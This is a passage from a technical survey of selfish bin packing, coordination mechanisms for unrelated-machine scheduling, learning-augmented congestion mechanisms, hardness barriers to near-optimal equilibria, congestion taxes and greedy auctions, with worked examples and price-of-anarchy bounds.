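The result does not extend to Λ = 3/4. BFD packs items of sizes 0.38, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30 into two bins, with loads of 0.71 and 0.61. The first load is below the threshold, so the item of size 0.38 pays an extra charge. Moving to the other bin raises that bin's load to 0.99 and removes the charge. With the linear density, the item's share falls from 0.759 to 0.757. Sizes closer to 1/3 give a similar example for any threshold above 2/3, so BFD's packing is no longer guaranteed to be stable if the designer raises the threshold even slightly.

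However, Λ = 2/3 allows worse equilibria. For the earlier list of 20 items of size 2/3, 20 of size 1/3 and 30 of size 1/30, BFD uses the optimal 21 bins, but the agents may settle on the stable packing that uses 30.

In that packing, each small item sits on top of one item of size 2/3 or two of size 1/3. Its cost there is zero at Λ = 2/3 but positive at Λ = 3/4. The packing is therefore not stable at Λ = 3/4, because the lowest-ranked small item could lower its cost by moving on top of another small item, where it would reach height 0.7. In general, with 2k items of size 2/3, 2k of size 1/3 and 3k of size 1/(3k), the bad packing at Λ = 2/3 uses 3k bins while the optimum uses 2k + 1, so the ratio approaches 3/2 as k grows.

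| Stacking rule | Worst stable packing | BFD's packing |
|---|---|---|
| Λ = 2/3 | at least 3/2 | strong equilibrium, ratio 11/9 |
| Λ = 3/4 | 4/3 | not always stable |
| Λ = 1, without the extra charge | 4/3 | strong equilibrium, ratio 11/9 |

The lower threshold suits a designer who can tell the agents where to start; otherwise, the higher one is a better fit. At Λ = 3/4, a planner could still start the agents from BFD's packing, and their moves would not increase the number of bins. But Wang and Zhang prove that a stable packing exists without tracing the agents' moves, so their proof does not guarantee that these moves ever end.

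Dropping budget balance removes the conflict, because the rule no longer needs the extra charge. Height alone then determines which bin an item prefers. When a group of items moves, every item larger than the group's largest member stays where BFD put it, so that member cannot reach a greater height than before. In the example with four items, the planner must cover about 0.08 of the cost of the first bin and 0.15 of the cost of the second.

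### When agents can split their items

A stable packing exists in all the packing games above, at least for thresholds up to 3/4, and the difficulty is to find or reach a good one. The difficulty is different in Hao and Michini's game, where agents can split their items into whole units. If the bins are identical, filling one bin after another gives an optimal packing.

Every equilibrium is also optimal. If a packing used more bins than necessary, everything in the emptiest bin would fit in the others. An agent with units in the emptiest bin would pay less per unit in any other bin, so the packing would not be an equilibrium.

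But an equilibrium may not exist, as in the earlier example with five items of size 5 and bins of capacity 8. The table shows one way agents A to E can use four bins.

| Bin | Contents | Load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 units of A, 3 of B | 8 |
| 2 | 2 units of B, 5 of C | 7 |
| 3 | 5 units of D | 5 |
| 4 | 5 units of E | 5 |

If each bin costs 1, C pays 5/7, or about 0.714. It can pay 3/8 + 2/7, or about 0.661, by putting three units in bin 3 and two in bin 4. This leaves B's two units alone in bin 2, where B now has to pay for the whole bin, so B moves its other three units there too. The new packing has the same form as the first, with E in C's old position, and the moves can go on forever.

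In an α-approximate equilibrium, no agent can reduce its payment by more than a factor of α. The packing in the table has α = 40/37, or about 1.081, and Hao and Michini report that no packing of these items does better. When all items have the same size and all bins are identical, one of two simple algorithms always achieves α ≤ 1.55 while using the fewest possible bins:

- Fill the bins one after another. This gives α ≤ 1 + q, where q is the item size divided by the capacity.
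- Put one whole item into each bin needed, then split the remaining items among the gaps. This gives α ≤ 1/(3q − 1) when q is between 1/2 and 2/3.

In the example, q is 5/8. The second algorithm produces the packing in the table, while the first leaves the last agent with four units in one bin and one unit alone in another. That agent pays 1.5 and could pay 1 by putting all its units into the last bin.

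When bins differ in capacity and cost, Hao and Michini's algorithm finds an approximately stable packing by repeatedly filling the bin with the lowest cost per unit. It guarantees α ≤ 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/β, where β is the smaller of the largest item size and the largest capacity, so the bound grows with β. The bound improves to α ≤ 2 if every item fits into every bin, or if all full bins cost the same per unit.

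Suppose a single agent has four units, and there are four bins of capacity 1 that cost 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. A fifth bin has capacity 4 and costs slightly more than 1. The algorithm uses the four small bins, at a total cost of about 2.08, because each is slightly cheaper per unit than the large bin would be for the units still unpacked. Using only the large bin would cost the agent about half as much.

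With different bins, even finding one agent's best choice is NP-hard, whereas in the original game an agent can compare its options with one addition per bin.

### Searching for an equilibrium by computer

Exact methods can still handle small games. Hao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints*, developed a method that finds the cheapest equilibrium or proves that none exists. In outline, it works as follows:

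1. Use integer programming to search for the cheapest packing, ignoring incentives at first.
2. For each candidate packing, compute every agent's best response. If no agent gains, keep the packing as the best equilibrium so far.
3. If an agent gains, add an inequality saying that it must not pay more than it would after that move. The inequality applies only in packings where the move fits. Then continue the search.

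The inequalities never exclude an equilibrium, so if the search ends without finding one, none exists. Hao and colleagues tested the method on 842 games with identical items and identical bins, with 4 to 10 agents and item sizes from 4 to 15. It found an equilibrium in 820 of them and proved that 15 have none, while the other 7 were unresolved after ten minutes. In those 15 games, each item fills between 57 and 74 per cent of a bin. Another 842 games, with varying items and bins, all had an equilibrium.

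Simple selfish moves did almost as well on these small games. When agents took turns making their best moves, restarting from random packings, they reached an equilibrium in 819 of the 842 games with identical items and bins.

For the 22 games without a known equilibrium, Hao and colleagues searched for the smallest possible α by repeatedly halving its possible range. They found packings with α between 1.009 and 1.081, so no agent could cut its payment by more than about 7.5 per cent. For the game with five items of size 5, they proved that α lies between 1.080 and 1.081, which agrees with 40/37.

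The method does not run in polynomial time. Its integer program has a separate variable for each combination of agent, bin, number of units and total load, so the program grows with the values of the capacities and item sizes rather than with their number of digits.

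## Machines that differ: what a local rule has to know

On identical machines, running longer jobs first keeps the makespan to at most 4/3 of the optimum. No such guarantee holds on unrelated machines, where a job's time can vary from machine to machine without any pattern. If a machine cannot run a job, the job's time there counts as infinite.

Two jobs are enough to show the problem.

| Job | Time on machine 1 | Time on machine 2 |
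|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 100 |
| b | 100 | 1 |

The optimum is 1, with each job on its fast machine. Under longest-first, the opposite assignment is also stable. Both jobs finish at 100, and either would finish at 101 if it moved, because it would be the shorter job on its new machine and run second. Replacing 100 with larger numbers makes the ratio arbitrarily large. The same assignment is stable if all jobs on a machine finish together, so that rule has no finite bound either.

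This assignment is not stable under shortest-first, because a job that moves to its fast machine runs first there. Immorlica and colleagues show that the makespan under shortest-first is at most m times the optimum on m machines. As the shortest-first greedy algorithm schedules the jobs one by one, each job raises the makespan by at most its shortest time on any machine, since it could have gone to that machine. The final makespan is therefore at most the sum of these shortest times, and the optimum is at least 1/m of that sum. The n jobs also reach an equilibrium within n rounds of best moves.

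### Why simple orders lose a factor of order m

The bound of m is nearly tight. Azar, Jain and Mirrokni gave a construction in *(Almost) Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling*. With three machines, it has ten jobs in three groups. The table shows how long one job from each group takes.

| Group | Number of jobs | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
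| First | 4 | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Second | 4 | impossible | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | impossible | impossible | 2 |

Suppose the first group's jobs are negligibly shorter than the second group's on machine 2, and the second group's are negligibly shorter than the third's on machine 3. Under shortest-first, the first group spreads evenly over machines 1 and 2 and occupies both until time 2. Two jobs of the second group then run on machine 2 and finish at times 3 and 4, while the other two occupy machine 3 until time 4. The third group's jobs wait for those two and finish at times 6 and 8. In the optimal schedule, each group runs on the machine with the same number, and all jobs finish by time 4.

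With more machines, the chain of groups continues, and each group pushes half of the next one onto a slower machine. This makes the ratio at least m/2, which settled a question about the greedy algorithm open since 1977.

The example also extends to rules other than shortest-first. If all the jobs that can run on a machine take the same time there, a strongly local rule, which uses only those times, can order them only by name. Suppose the designer has fixed an order of names for each machine. An adversary can put the last two names in machine 3's order into the third group, and the last four of the remaining names in machine 2's order into the second group. The jobs then delay each other as before. Azar and colleagues conclude that every deterministic strongly local order loses a factor of at least m/2, even if the machines use different orders.

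Drawing the order at random does not help much. Immorlica and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy of a random order is between m − 1 and 2m − 1.

### Ordering jobs by inefficiency

A local rule can also use its jobs' processing times on other machines. In the example, these times show that the second group's jobs take twice as long on machine 3 as on machine 2, while the third group's jobs can run only on machine 3.

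Azar and colleagues turn this into a priority order. Let tᵢⱼ be the time job i takes on machine j, and let qᵢ be its shortest time on any machine. The inefficiency of job i on machine j is

ρᵢⱼ = tᵢⱼ / qᵢ,

and each machine runs its jobs in increasing order of inefficiency. In the example, the third group now goes first on machine 3, and the makespan falls from 8 to 6.

In general, every pure equilibrium has a makespan of at most (2 log₂ m + 4) · OPT. For 1,000 machines, this bound is about 24 times the optimum, while the worst case for shortest-first is at least 500 times the optimum. The proof counts each unfinished job at its shortest processing time on any machine and shows that this total at least halves in every period of length 2 · OPT.

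The r-th period ends at time 2r · OPT. For each machine j, let ρ be the lowest inefficiency on j among the jobs that an optimal schedule runs there but that are still unfinished in the equilibrium at that time. The job with this inefficiency needs at most OPT on j, yet it does not move there, so j must be busy with jobs of inefficiency at most ρ until at least (2r − 1) · OPT. In the first half of the period, j therefore completes at least OPT/ρ of work, measured by each job's shortest processing time. The optimal schedule runs the unfinished jobs on j within OPT, at inefficiency ρ or more, so they amount to at most OPT/ρ of work. Summed over all machines, the work completed during the period is at least as large as the work that remains.

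After about log₂ m periods, at most 1/m of the original work is left, which is no more than OPT. Any remaining job could then move to its fastest machine, where only jobs of inefficiency 1 run ahead of it, and finish within another 2 · OPT.

No local order does much better. Take four machines and three jobs of length 1, where job x can use machines 1 and 3, job y can use 2 and 4, and job z can use 1 and 2. If x and y have priority over z, they can stably take machines 1 and 2, and z then finishes at time 2. The optimum is 1, with x on machine 3 and y on machine 4. All inefficiencies are 1, so the rule can again order the jobs only by name. Each doubling of the number of machines can add 1 to the latest finishing time, which gives a ratio of log₂ m. Azar and colleagues argued that an adversary can find such a set of jobs for any local orders the designer fixes. Caragiannis (2011), in *Efficient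 coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling*, notes that their proof contained an error, which Fleischer and Svitkina later fixed.

### When no assignment is stable

The bound for the inefficiency order covers only pure equilibria, and a game may have none. Azar and colleagues found a game with none by solving a mathematical program.

| Job | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
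|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 20 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| T | impossible | impossible | impossible | 50 |
| u | 2 | 12 | impossible | 1.98 |
| v | 4 | 24 | 25 | 3.95 |
| w | 5 | 28 | impossible | 4.9 |

Job T runs first on machine 4 and occupies it until time 50, so no other job goes there. Job S runs first on machine 1 and finishes at time 20. After S, machine 1's priority order is u, v, w, while machine 2's is w, u, v.

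Suppose w is on machine 2. Job u would finish at 40 behind w, so it chooses machine 1 and finishes at 22. Job v would finish at 26 behind u, so it takes machine 3 and finishes at 25. But now w can finish at 27 on machine 1 instead of 28, so it moves. With w gone, u moves to machine 2 and finishes at 12, and v moves to machine 1 and finishes at 24. v's move delays w until 29, so w returns to machine 2, and the cycle repeats.

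With only two machines, the inefficiency order always has an equilibrium. With more machines it may not, so Azar and colleagues restored equilibria by dividing every machine into about log₂ m sub-machines. The first runs jobs with inefficiency from 1 up to 2, the second runs those from 2 up to 4, and so on. Each sub-machine gets an equal share of the machine's time, even if it has nothing to run, and runs its shortest jobs first. If jobs make their best moves in turn, they reach an equilibrium within n rounds, but the price of anarchy rises to order log² m.

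### Delays in place of an order

Caragiannis designed three mechanisms that set each job's finishing time by a formula instead of running the jobs one after another. A machine can implement any such formula if, by each finishing time, it can complete all the jobs due by then. The formulas slow a job down on machines where it is inefficient, which gives it a reason to choose another machine.

Under the first mechanism, ACOORD, job i on machine j finishes at

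ρᵢⱼ^(1/d) · L,

where L is the total length on machine j of job i and the jobs there with earlier names, and d is a whole number that the designer chooses. In the example with jobs a and b, suppose d = 2 and each job is on its slow machine, where its inefficiency is 100. The formula multiplies its finishing time by √100 = 10. The first job by name would finish at 1,000, but on its fast machine it would finish at 1, so it moves.

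Equilibria always exist, because a job's finishing time depends only on jobs with earlier names. The jobs settle one by one, within n rounds of best moves, as they do under longest-first on identical machines.

To bound the price of anarchy, raise the formula to the power d and multiply by qᵢ. Each job turns out to minimize tᵢⱼ · L^d, which is roughly proportional to the amount it adds to the sum of all machines' loads raised to the power d + 1. For large d, the fullest machine dominates this sum, so jobs that keep it small also keep the makespan small. Caragiannis proves that the last finishing time is at most

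(e · (d + 1) · m^(1/(d+1)) + 1) · OPT.

If d + 1 is close to the natural logarithm of m, then m^(1/(d+1)) is close to e and the bound is of order log m. For 1,000 machines and d = 6, the bound is about 52. The inefficiency order has a better proven constant but may have no equilibrium. A designer who does not know m can still use a constant d and get a bound of order m^(1/(d+1)), which is lower than the factor of order m for strongly local orders.

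BCOORD, the second mechanism, uses the same formula with the machine's total load as L, so jobs do not need names. This helps when job owners want to stay anonymous or the system is too large to name every job. BCOORD also lowers the price of anarchy to order log m / log log m, below what any local ordering can achieve. However, jobs may keep switching machines under BCOORD, and it is unknown whether an equilibrium always exists.

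The third rule, CCOORD, also works without names. It replaces L^d with d! times the sum of all products of d lengths on the machine, with repeated lengths allowed. For two jobs of lengths 1 and 2 with d = 2, this is 2 · (1 + 2 + 4) = 14, so both finish at √14 ≈ 3.74 if neither is faster elsewhere. Selfish moves always end under this rule. The price of anarchy is at most of order log² m, and the best equilibrium is within order log m of the optimum. In the conference version of the paper, Caragiannis shows that the jobs reach a schedule within order log² m of the optimum after at most order n log² m best moves, though this schedule may not yet be an equilibrium.

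### An "almost ideal" mechanism

Caragiannis and Fanelli (2016), in *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling*, changed the coefficients of these products to get a fourth mechanism, DCOORD. For a set S of jobs with total length L on a machine, let

Λ(S) = (d · L^(d+1) + the sum of t^(d+1) over the jobs in S) / (d + 1),

where t is a job's length on that machine. Job i then finishes at

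((Λ(S) − Λ(S without i)) / qᵢ)^(1/d).

The numerator is the amount that job i adds to Λ. With lengths 1 and 2 and d = 2, Λ is 21 for both jobs together, 1 for the first alone and 8 for the second alone, so the first adds 13 and the second adds 20. If neither job is faster elsewhere, the first finishes at √13 ≈ 3.61 and the second at √(20/2) ≈ 3.16. If the second had length 1 on another machine, it would finish at √20 ≈ 4.47 on this one.

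When a job moves, the sum of Λ over all machines changes by qᵢ times the difference between the dth powers of the job's new and old finishing times. Every profitable move therefore lowers the sum, so the moves must end.

The same total can be used to show that some equilibrium is good. If the jobs start from an optimal schedule, the total is at most m · OPT^(d+1) and never rises. Since Λ is at least d/(d + 1) times L^(d+1), every load in the resulting equilibrium is at most ((d + 1)m/d)^(1/(d+1)) · OPT. This bound is a constant times OPT when d is of order log m. A job's finishing time is not much larger, since the job could move to its fastest machine.

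For d of order log m, Caragiannis and Fanelli prove a price of anarchy of order log m and a constant price of stability. With 1,000 machines and d = 6, their formulas give about 38 for the worst equilibrium and about 5 for the best. Under ACOORD, even the best equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by a factor of order log m.

The table compares the rules. All of them use the times on the machine itself, and the second column lists what else they need.

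| Rule | Other information | Pure equilibrium | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest first | names for ties | not always | unbounded |
| All finish together | none | always | unbounded |
| Shortest first | names for ties | always | m/2 to m |
| Random order | none | unknown | m − 1 to 2m − 1 |
| Inefficiency order | times elsewhere, names | not always | order log m |
| Sub-machines | times elsewhere, names, m | always | order log² m |
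| ACOORD | times elsewhere, names, m | always | order log m |
| BCOORD | times elsewhere, m | unknown | order log m / log log m |
| CCOORD | times elsewhere, m | always | at most order log² m |
| DCOORD | times elsewhere, m | always | at most order log m |

Caragiannis and Fanelli cite a result by Abed and Huang that no deterministic mechanism has a price of anarchy below order log m / log log m. BCOORD matches this limit, and DCOORD is within a factor of log log m of it.

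### When the goal is the sum of finishing times

Strongly local rules do much better when the social cost is the weighted sum of finishing times instead of the makespan. Smith's Rule, which orders jobs by length divided by weight, then stays within a factor of 4 of the optimum. With equal weights, the rule is the same as shortest-first.

A bad equilibrium raises the sum of completion times less than it raises the makespan, because a few long waits hardly affect the sum. The bad equilibrium with jobs x, y and z has an eight-machine version with seven jobs. Four of them finish at time 1, two at time 2 and one at time 3. The makespan is three times the optimum, but the sum is 11 against an optimal 7. As the number of machines grows, the makespan's ratio to its optimum grows without limit, while the sum's ratio stays below 2.

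Cole and colleagues prove the bound of 4 by representing the jobs on each machine as a function. For a number y, F(y) is the total weight of a machine's jobs whose ratio of length to weight on that machine is at least y, and F* is the same function for the optimal assignment. The integral of F·F* over y, summed over all machines, is written ∫F·F*. For each pair of jobs on the same machine, one from each assignment, it adds the weight of the job that would run later times the length of the other.

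Let C be the cost of the equilibrium and C* that of the optimum, and let E be the sum of weight times length in the optimal assignment. Three facts are enough:

- Counting pairs within one assignment gives ∫F² ≤ 2C and ∫F*² = 2C* − E.
- No job gains by moving to its machine in the optimal assignment, so C ≤ E + ∫F·F*.
- F·F* is at most F²/4 + F*², because (F/2 − F*)² is never negative.

Together they give C ≤ E + C/2 + 2C* − E, so C ≤ 4C*.

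The bound of 4 is the best possible for deterministic strongly local rules that run jobs without interruption, idle time or delayed release. Smith's Rule does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, but Proportional Sharing and Rand do, and their prices of anarchy are lower. When jobs have equal weights, Proportional Sharing splits a machine's capacity equally among its jobs, and its price of anarchy is 2.5 for the sum of finishing times but of order m for the makespan.

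The bound for Smith's Rule also holds in more general games. *Optimal coordination mechanisms for multi-job scheduling games* (2014) proves it for players who each own several jobs. *Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* (2025) extends it to congestion games, where a player may use several resources at once. For any equilibrium, the proof constructs a lower bound on the optimal cost that is at least a quarter of the equilibrium's cost. The bound of 4 is tight even when all jobs have length 1 and differ only in which machines they can use.

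### When the designer has a forecast

In *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou and colleagues give the designer a possibly wrong forecast of total demand. They study congestion games in which a resource's travel time is a polynomial of degree at most k in its traffic. As before, the designer may only add delay, and the added delay counts towards the social cost.

Their mechanism uses the forecast to compute a target amount of traffic for each resource. The travel time is unchanged up to the target and jumps to a higher value above it. The higher value depends on a parameter β, between 1 and k + 1, that reflects how much the designer trusts the forecast. For example, a travel time of ax + b becomes βax + b above the target.

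Consider Pigou's network, with travel time x on the first link and 1 on the second. Suppose β = 2 and the forecast is one unit of traffic. The target for the first link is then 1/2, and the mechanism raises that link's travel time to 2x when traffic exceeds the target. If the forecast is correct, half the traffic uses each link, which is optimal. But suppose the forecast is 0.2 and the actual traffic is 0.5. The target is then 0.2, and all the traffic still uses the first link, where it takes time 1 instead of 0.5. The total travel time is twice the optimum, but would have been optimal without the mechanism.

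Christodoulou and colleagues call the guarantee for a correct forecast consistency and the guarantee for an arbitrarily wrong one robustness. Both concern particular equilibria that minimize a potential function. When each user is a tiny part of the traffic, the bounds are

consistency: 1 / (β · (1 − (k/(k + 1)) · (β/(k + 1))^(1/k))),

robustness: β(k + 1).

For players of noticeable size, the consistency bound is (k + 1)/β and the robustness bound is again β(k + 1). More trust therefore improves the guarantee when the forecast is correct and weakens it when the forecast is wrong.

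For tiny users and travel times of the form ax + b, the two bounds simplify to 4/(β(4 − β)) and 2β. In this case, Christodoulou and colleagues also have a stronger bound, which covers every equilibrium under any forecast.

| β | Some equilibrium, correct forecast | Every equilibrium, any forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| √2 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

Full trust is riskier for higher degrees. With k = 4, the original price of anarchy is about 2.15. With β = 5, the best equilibrium is optimal if the forecast is correct and within a factor of 25 of optimal if it is wrong. The bound on every equilibrium is 5⁵ = 3,125.

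Christodoulou and colleagues prove that in general congestion games, no mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal under a correct forecast has a finite robustness bound, whether the users are tiny or not. Parallel links are an exception. Christodoulou and colleagues cite a separate paper with a mechanism for tiny users on such links that makes every equilibrium optimal if the forecast is correct and keeps every equilibrium within a factor of k + 1 of the optimum if it is not.

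If a mechanism for tiny users guarantees an optimal equilibrium when the forecast is correct, even an arbitrarily small forecast error can restore the original price of anarchy. This holds, for example, in networks with several origins and destinations, but Christodoulou and colleagues obtain a positive result for networks with only one of each.

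## How close equilibria can come to the best polynomial-time algorithm

The lower bounds for unrelated machines come from the limited information available to a local rule, so they hold even for a designer with unlimited computing time. It is less obvious that limited computing time should restrict equilibria, because the definition of an equilibrium does not involve computation. Selfish agents might settle on outcomes that no fast algorithm could find. In selfish bin packing, for example, there is always a stable packing that is optimal, although finding an optimal packing is NP-hard.

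Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2014) proves that, for a wide class of rules computable in polynomial time, the equilibria cannot all outperform the best polynomial-time algorithm.

### From hardness to bad equilibria

Roughgarden's first example is congestion games. Each agent chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource costs its users an amount that depends on how many there are. The social cost is the sum of the agents' costs. The argument has five premises:

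1. Every game has a pure equilibrium.
2. A fast algorithm can check whether an outcome is an equilibrium.
3. A fast algorithm can compute the social cost of an outcome.
4. Approximating the optimal cost within any factor below ρ is NP-hard. More precisely, a fast algorithm turns each instance of some NP-complete problem into a game and a number C\*. The optimal cost is at most C\* if the answer is yes, and at least ρ · C\* if the answer is no.
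5. NP ≠ coNP.

The last premise is that NP ≠ coNP. When the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is always a short proof that a fast algorithm can check. For PARTITION, the proof is the two groups of numbers. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a method that always gives a short proof when the answer is no, and NP ≠ coNP means that no such method exists.

Suppose the price of anarchy is some α below ρ, and let C be the cost of any equilibrium of the game. If the answer is yes, C is at most α · C\*, which is less than ρ · C\*. If the answer is no, every outcome costs at least ρ · C\*, so C is at least ρ · C\*. Comparing C with ρ · C\* therefore gives the answer, and the equilibrium is a short proof of that answer in both cases. This contradicts the fifth premise, so the price of anarchy is at least ρ.

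For correlated equilibria, the lower bound needs only the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP, because a fast algorithm can find such an equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws an outcome from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by ignoring the advice. If all correlated equilibria were within a factor below ρ of the optimum, computing one would solve the NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

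The argument barely uses the agents' costs, so it applies to any game on the same optimization problem that meets the premises. Earlier lower bounds on the price of anarchy needed a specific bad game, which researchers had to rebuild whenever the costs changed. Roughgarden uses the term "game plan" for a way of turning each instance of a problem into a game. One of his examples is coordination mechanisms for scheduling, where each choice of local rules is a game plan. His general theorems require that a fast algorithm can produce the game and compute the agents' expected payoffs, and that the agents' choices can produce every feasible solution.

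The resulting bounds can be weak. For the weighted sum of finishing times on machines that differ, the known hardness results show only that the ratio is greater than 1, while the best guarantee Roughgarden lists is Rand's bound of 32/15 (about 2.133). If the costs in a congestion game are polynomials of degree d, Roughgarden's hardness result gives a factor of order (βd)^(d/2) for some constant β. The exact price of anarchy without intervention is much larger, roughly (d/ln d)^(d+1).

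### Rules the barrier does not cover

A rule can avoid the barrier if it solves the hard problem itself. A designer with unlimited computing time could compute the optimum and leave each agent only one sensible choice. In auctions that use the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, bidders report their values, and the mechanism computes the best allocation and sets payments that make honest reporting each bidder's best strategy. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium that yields the best allocation, but computing that allocation is NP-hard for many auctions.

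The barrier also does not apply directly when equilibria are hard to check, as they are for rectangles with exact packing. If the game instead uses NFDH as the admission test, the argument can apply.

Equilibria that do not always exist are another exception, because they might exist only in games where the optimum is easy to find. When a seller auctions several goods separately and each winner pays its bid, every pure equilibrium is optimal, however complicated the bidders' preferences are. But many such auctions have no pure equilibrium. A good bound on pure equilibria is therefore less impressive for a rule, such as the inefficiency order on unrelated machines, that does not guarantee one exists.

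The barrier limits the worst equilibrium but not the best. In congestion games with polynomial costs, the price of stability grows only linearly with the degree, much more slowly than the factor below which approximation is NP-hard. These games therefore have good equilibria, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one to recommend to the agents.

Ruling out implausible equilibria does not necessarily help. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) uses Roughgarden's method to prove lower bounds for perfect and proper equilibria, two stricter versions of Nash equilibrium that account for small mistakes by agents.

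### Taxes that reach the limit

In congestion games, taxes can lead selfish agents to do as well as the best polynomial-time algorithm. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) finds the exact factor below which approximation is computationally hard, and designs taxes whose price of anarchy matches it.

Let ℓ(x) be what each user of a resource pays when it has x users, so that the resource adds x · ℓ(x) to the social cost. Paccagnan and Gairing assume that ℓ never falls and that x · ℓ(x) is convex. They prove that approximating the minimum social cost is NP-hard within any factor below

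ρ = the maximum over x = 1, 2, 3, … of E[P · ℓ(P)] / (x · ℓ(x)),

where P is a random number from the Poisson distribution with mean x. This distribution describes how many users a resource gets when many agents each choose it independently with a small probability.

For ℓ(x) = x, the maximum is at x = 1, and the factor is the average of P², which is 2. The proof builds two kinds of games that are NP-hard to tell apart. In the first, the agents can coordinate so that every resource has exactly one user and costs 1. In the second, they cannot avoid colliding almost as often as if they had chosen at random, so the average cost per resource is close to 2.

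For quadratic costs, the factor is the average of P³, which is 5. For polynomial costs of degree d, it is the (d + 1)th Bell number, which is the number of ways to divide d + 1 objects into groups. The factor is much closer to 1 when congestion has little effect on costs. For example, it is 1.1 if ℓ(x) = ax + b and a is at most 10 per cent of a + b on every resource.

To compute the taxes, the designer first lets each agent split itself among its options. These splits give each resource an expected number of users, v. The designer chooses the splits that minimize the sum of E[P · ℓ(P)] over all resources, where P now has mean v. This problem is convex, so a fast algorithm can solve it to any desired accuracy. The resulting values of v determine the taxes.

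When ℓ(x) = x, the tax on each resource is simply v, so each of its x users pays x + v. The proof that all equilibria are within a factor of 2 of the optimum is short. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to another option, so no agent gains on average by drawing an option at random from its split. After such a switch, a resource has at most x + 1 users, so summing over all agents gives

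Σ x(x + v) ≤ Σ v(x + 1 + v),

where the sums run over the resources. The xv terms cancel, which leaves Σ x² ≤ Σ (v² + v). The left side is the social cost of the equilibrium. The right side is the minimum of the convex problem, so it is no larger than the value for an optimal assignment, where the number of users o on each resource is a whole number. Since o² + o is at most 2o², the equilibrium costs at most twice the optimum.

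For other cost functions, the tax may depend on the number of users. Paccagnan and Gairing choose the tax to produce a similar cancellation, so the price of anarchy is at most ρ. Solving the convex problem approximately adds an error that the designer can make arbitrarily small.

An example with three agents shows how a tax removes a bad equilibrium. Agent i can use either its own two resources, gᵢ and hᵢ, or the other two agents' h resources and the next agent's g resource. The cost of each resource equals its number of users.

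| | Own two resources | Three other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per agent if everyone chooses this | 2 | 5 |
| Cost to an agent who leaves this option alone | 6 | 5 |
| The same two costs with the tax | 4 and 9 | 8 and 7 |

Without taxes, every agent using three resources is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 15 instead of the optimal 6. This ratio of 2.5 is the worst possible for linear costs. In the solution to the convex problem, each agent uses its own two resources, so v = 1 everywhere and each resource gets a tax of 1. An agent is then better off with its own two resources whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is optimal.

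These taxes are not coordination mechanisms in the original sense, because the social cost excludes the payments and the designer needs to know the agents' options in advance. Paccagnan and Gairing report that the best taxes based only on local information achieve 2.012 for linear costs and 5.101 for quadratic ones, only slightly worse than the 2 and 5 achieved when the options are known.

The taxes also lead to a good algorithm for a planner with full control. The planner computes a correlated equilibrium of the taxed game that mixes only a moderate number of outcomes, then picks the outcome with the lowest cost. This cost is at most the equilibrium's average, so it is within the same factor of the optimum. For ℓ(x) = x + 1, this improves the best previous guarantee from 2 to 1.5.

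Minimizing the price of anarchy may make the best equilibrium worse, a trade-off that *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) studies. Wang and Zhang's stacking rule involves a similar choice between a better worst case and a good packing that a planner can compute.

### Greedy allocation by bids

Auctions of several goods are also packing problems, with the constraint that no good is sold twice. Lucier and Borodin (2009), in *Price of Anarchy for Greedy Auctions*, study a greedy auction rule. Agents bid on sets of goods, and the rule goes through the bids in order of priority, accepting a bid if its goods are still available and the agent has not already won. The more an agent bids for a set, the higher the priority of that bid.

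Because these rules use payments and a central algorithm that receives all the bids, they are further from the original coordination mechanisms than a machine's priority order is. The designer now wants to maximize the total value of the goods to their winners, so the approximation ratio and the price of anarchy are the optimal value divided by the value achieved.

If the greedy algorithm has an approximation ratio of c, the price of anarchy is close to c:

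| Payment | Equilibria | Bound | For c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's own bid | pure | c | 2 |
| Winner's own bid | agents know only the distribution of others' values | c/(1 − e^(−c)) | 2.31 |
| Lowest bid that would have won | as above, if no agent bids above its value | c + 1 | 3 |

The bounds in the second and third rows are for agents whose values are independent. If the values are correlated and the priorities are fixed in advance, the bound is 4c under either payment rule. Pure equilibria may not exist, so the bound of c does not cover every auction.

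The proof relies on a property called strong loser-independence, which means that if several losing bids change, and each would still lose if it alone changed, the outcome stays the same. Greedy algorithms have this property because they accept bids one at a time. At the first step where the old and new runs differ, a bid that wins in one of the runs must have changed. If it wins in the new run, it would also have won if it alone had changed, because the earlier steps are identical.

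An algorithm that always finds the best allocation lacks this property. Suppose one agent bids 10 for goods *a* and *b* together, another bids 3 for *a*, and a third bids 3 for *b*. The first agent wins. If only one of the small bids rises to 6, the two total 9 and still lose, but if both rise to 6, they total 12 and win. The optimal algorithm does satisfy loser-independence, a weaker property from *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing* (Chekuri and Gamzu, 2009) that concerns changes by a single losing agent.

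To bound pure equilibria when winners pay their own bids, let each agent's target be the set it gets in an optimal allocation. Let its threshold be the lowest bid that would win this set against the others' current bids. The proof has two steps:

1. Raise every losing bid on a target to just below its threshold. Each raised bid would still lose on its own, so the outcome stays the same. The algorithm is within a factor of c of the optimum for the raised bids too, so the thresholds add up to at most c times the winning bids.
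2. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by bidding just above its threshold. The value of its target is therefore at most its threshold plus its current profit, which is the value of what it wins minus its bid. Summing over all agents, the optimal value is at most the value achieved plus c − 1 times the winning bids. Winners do not bid above their values, so this is at most c times the value achieved.

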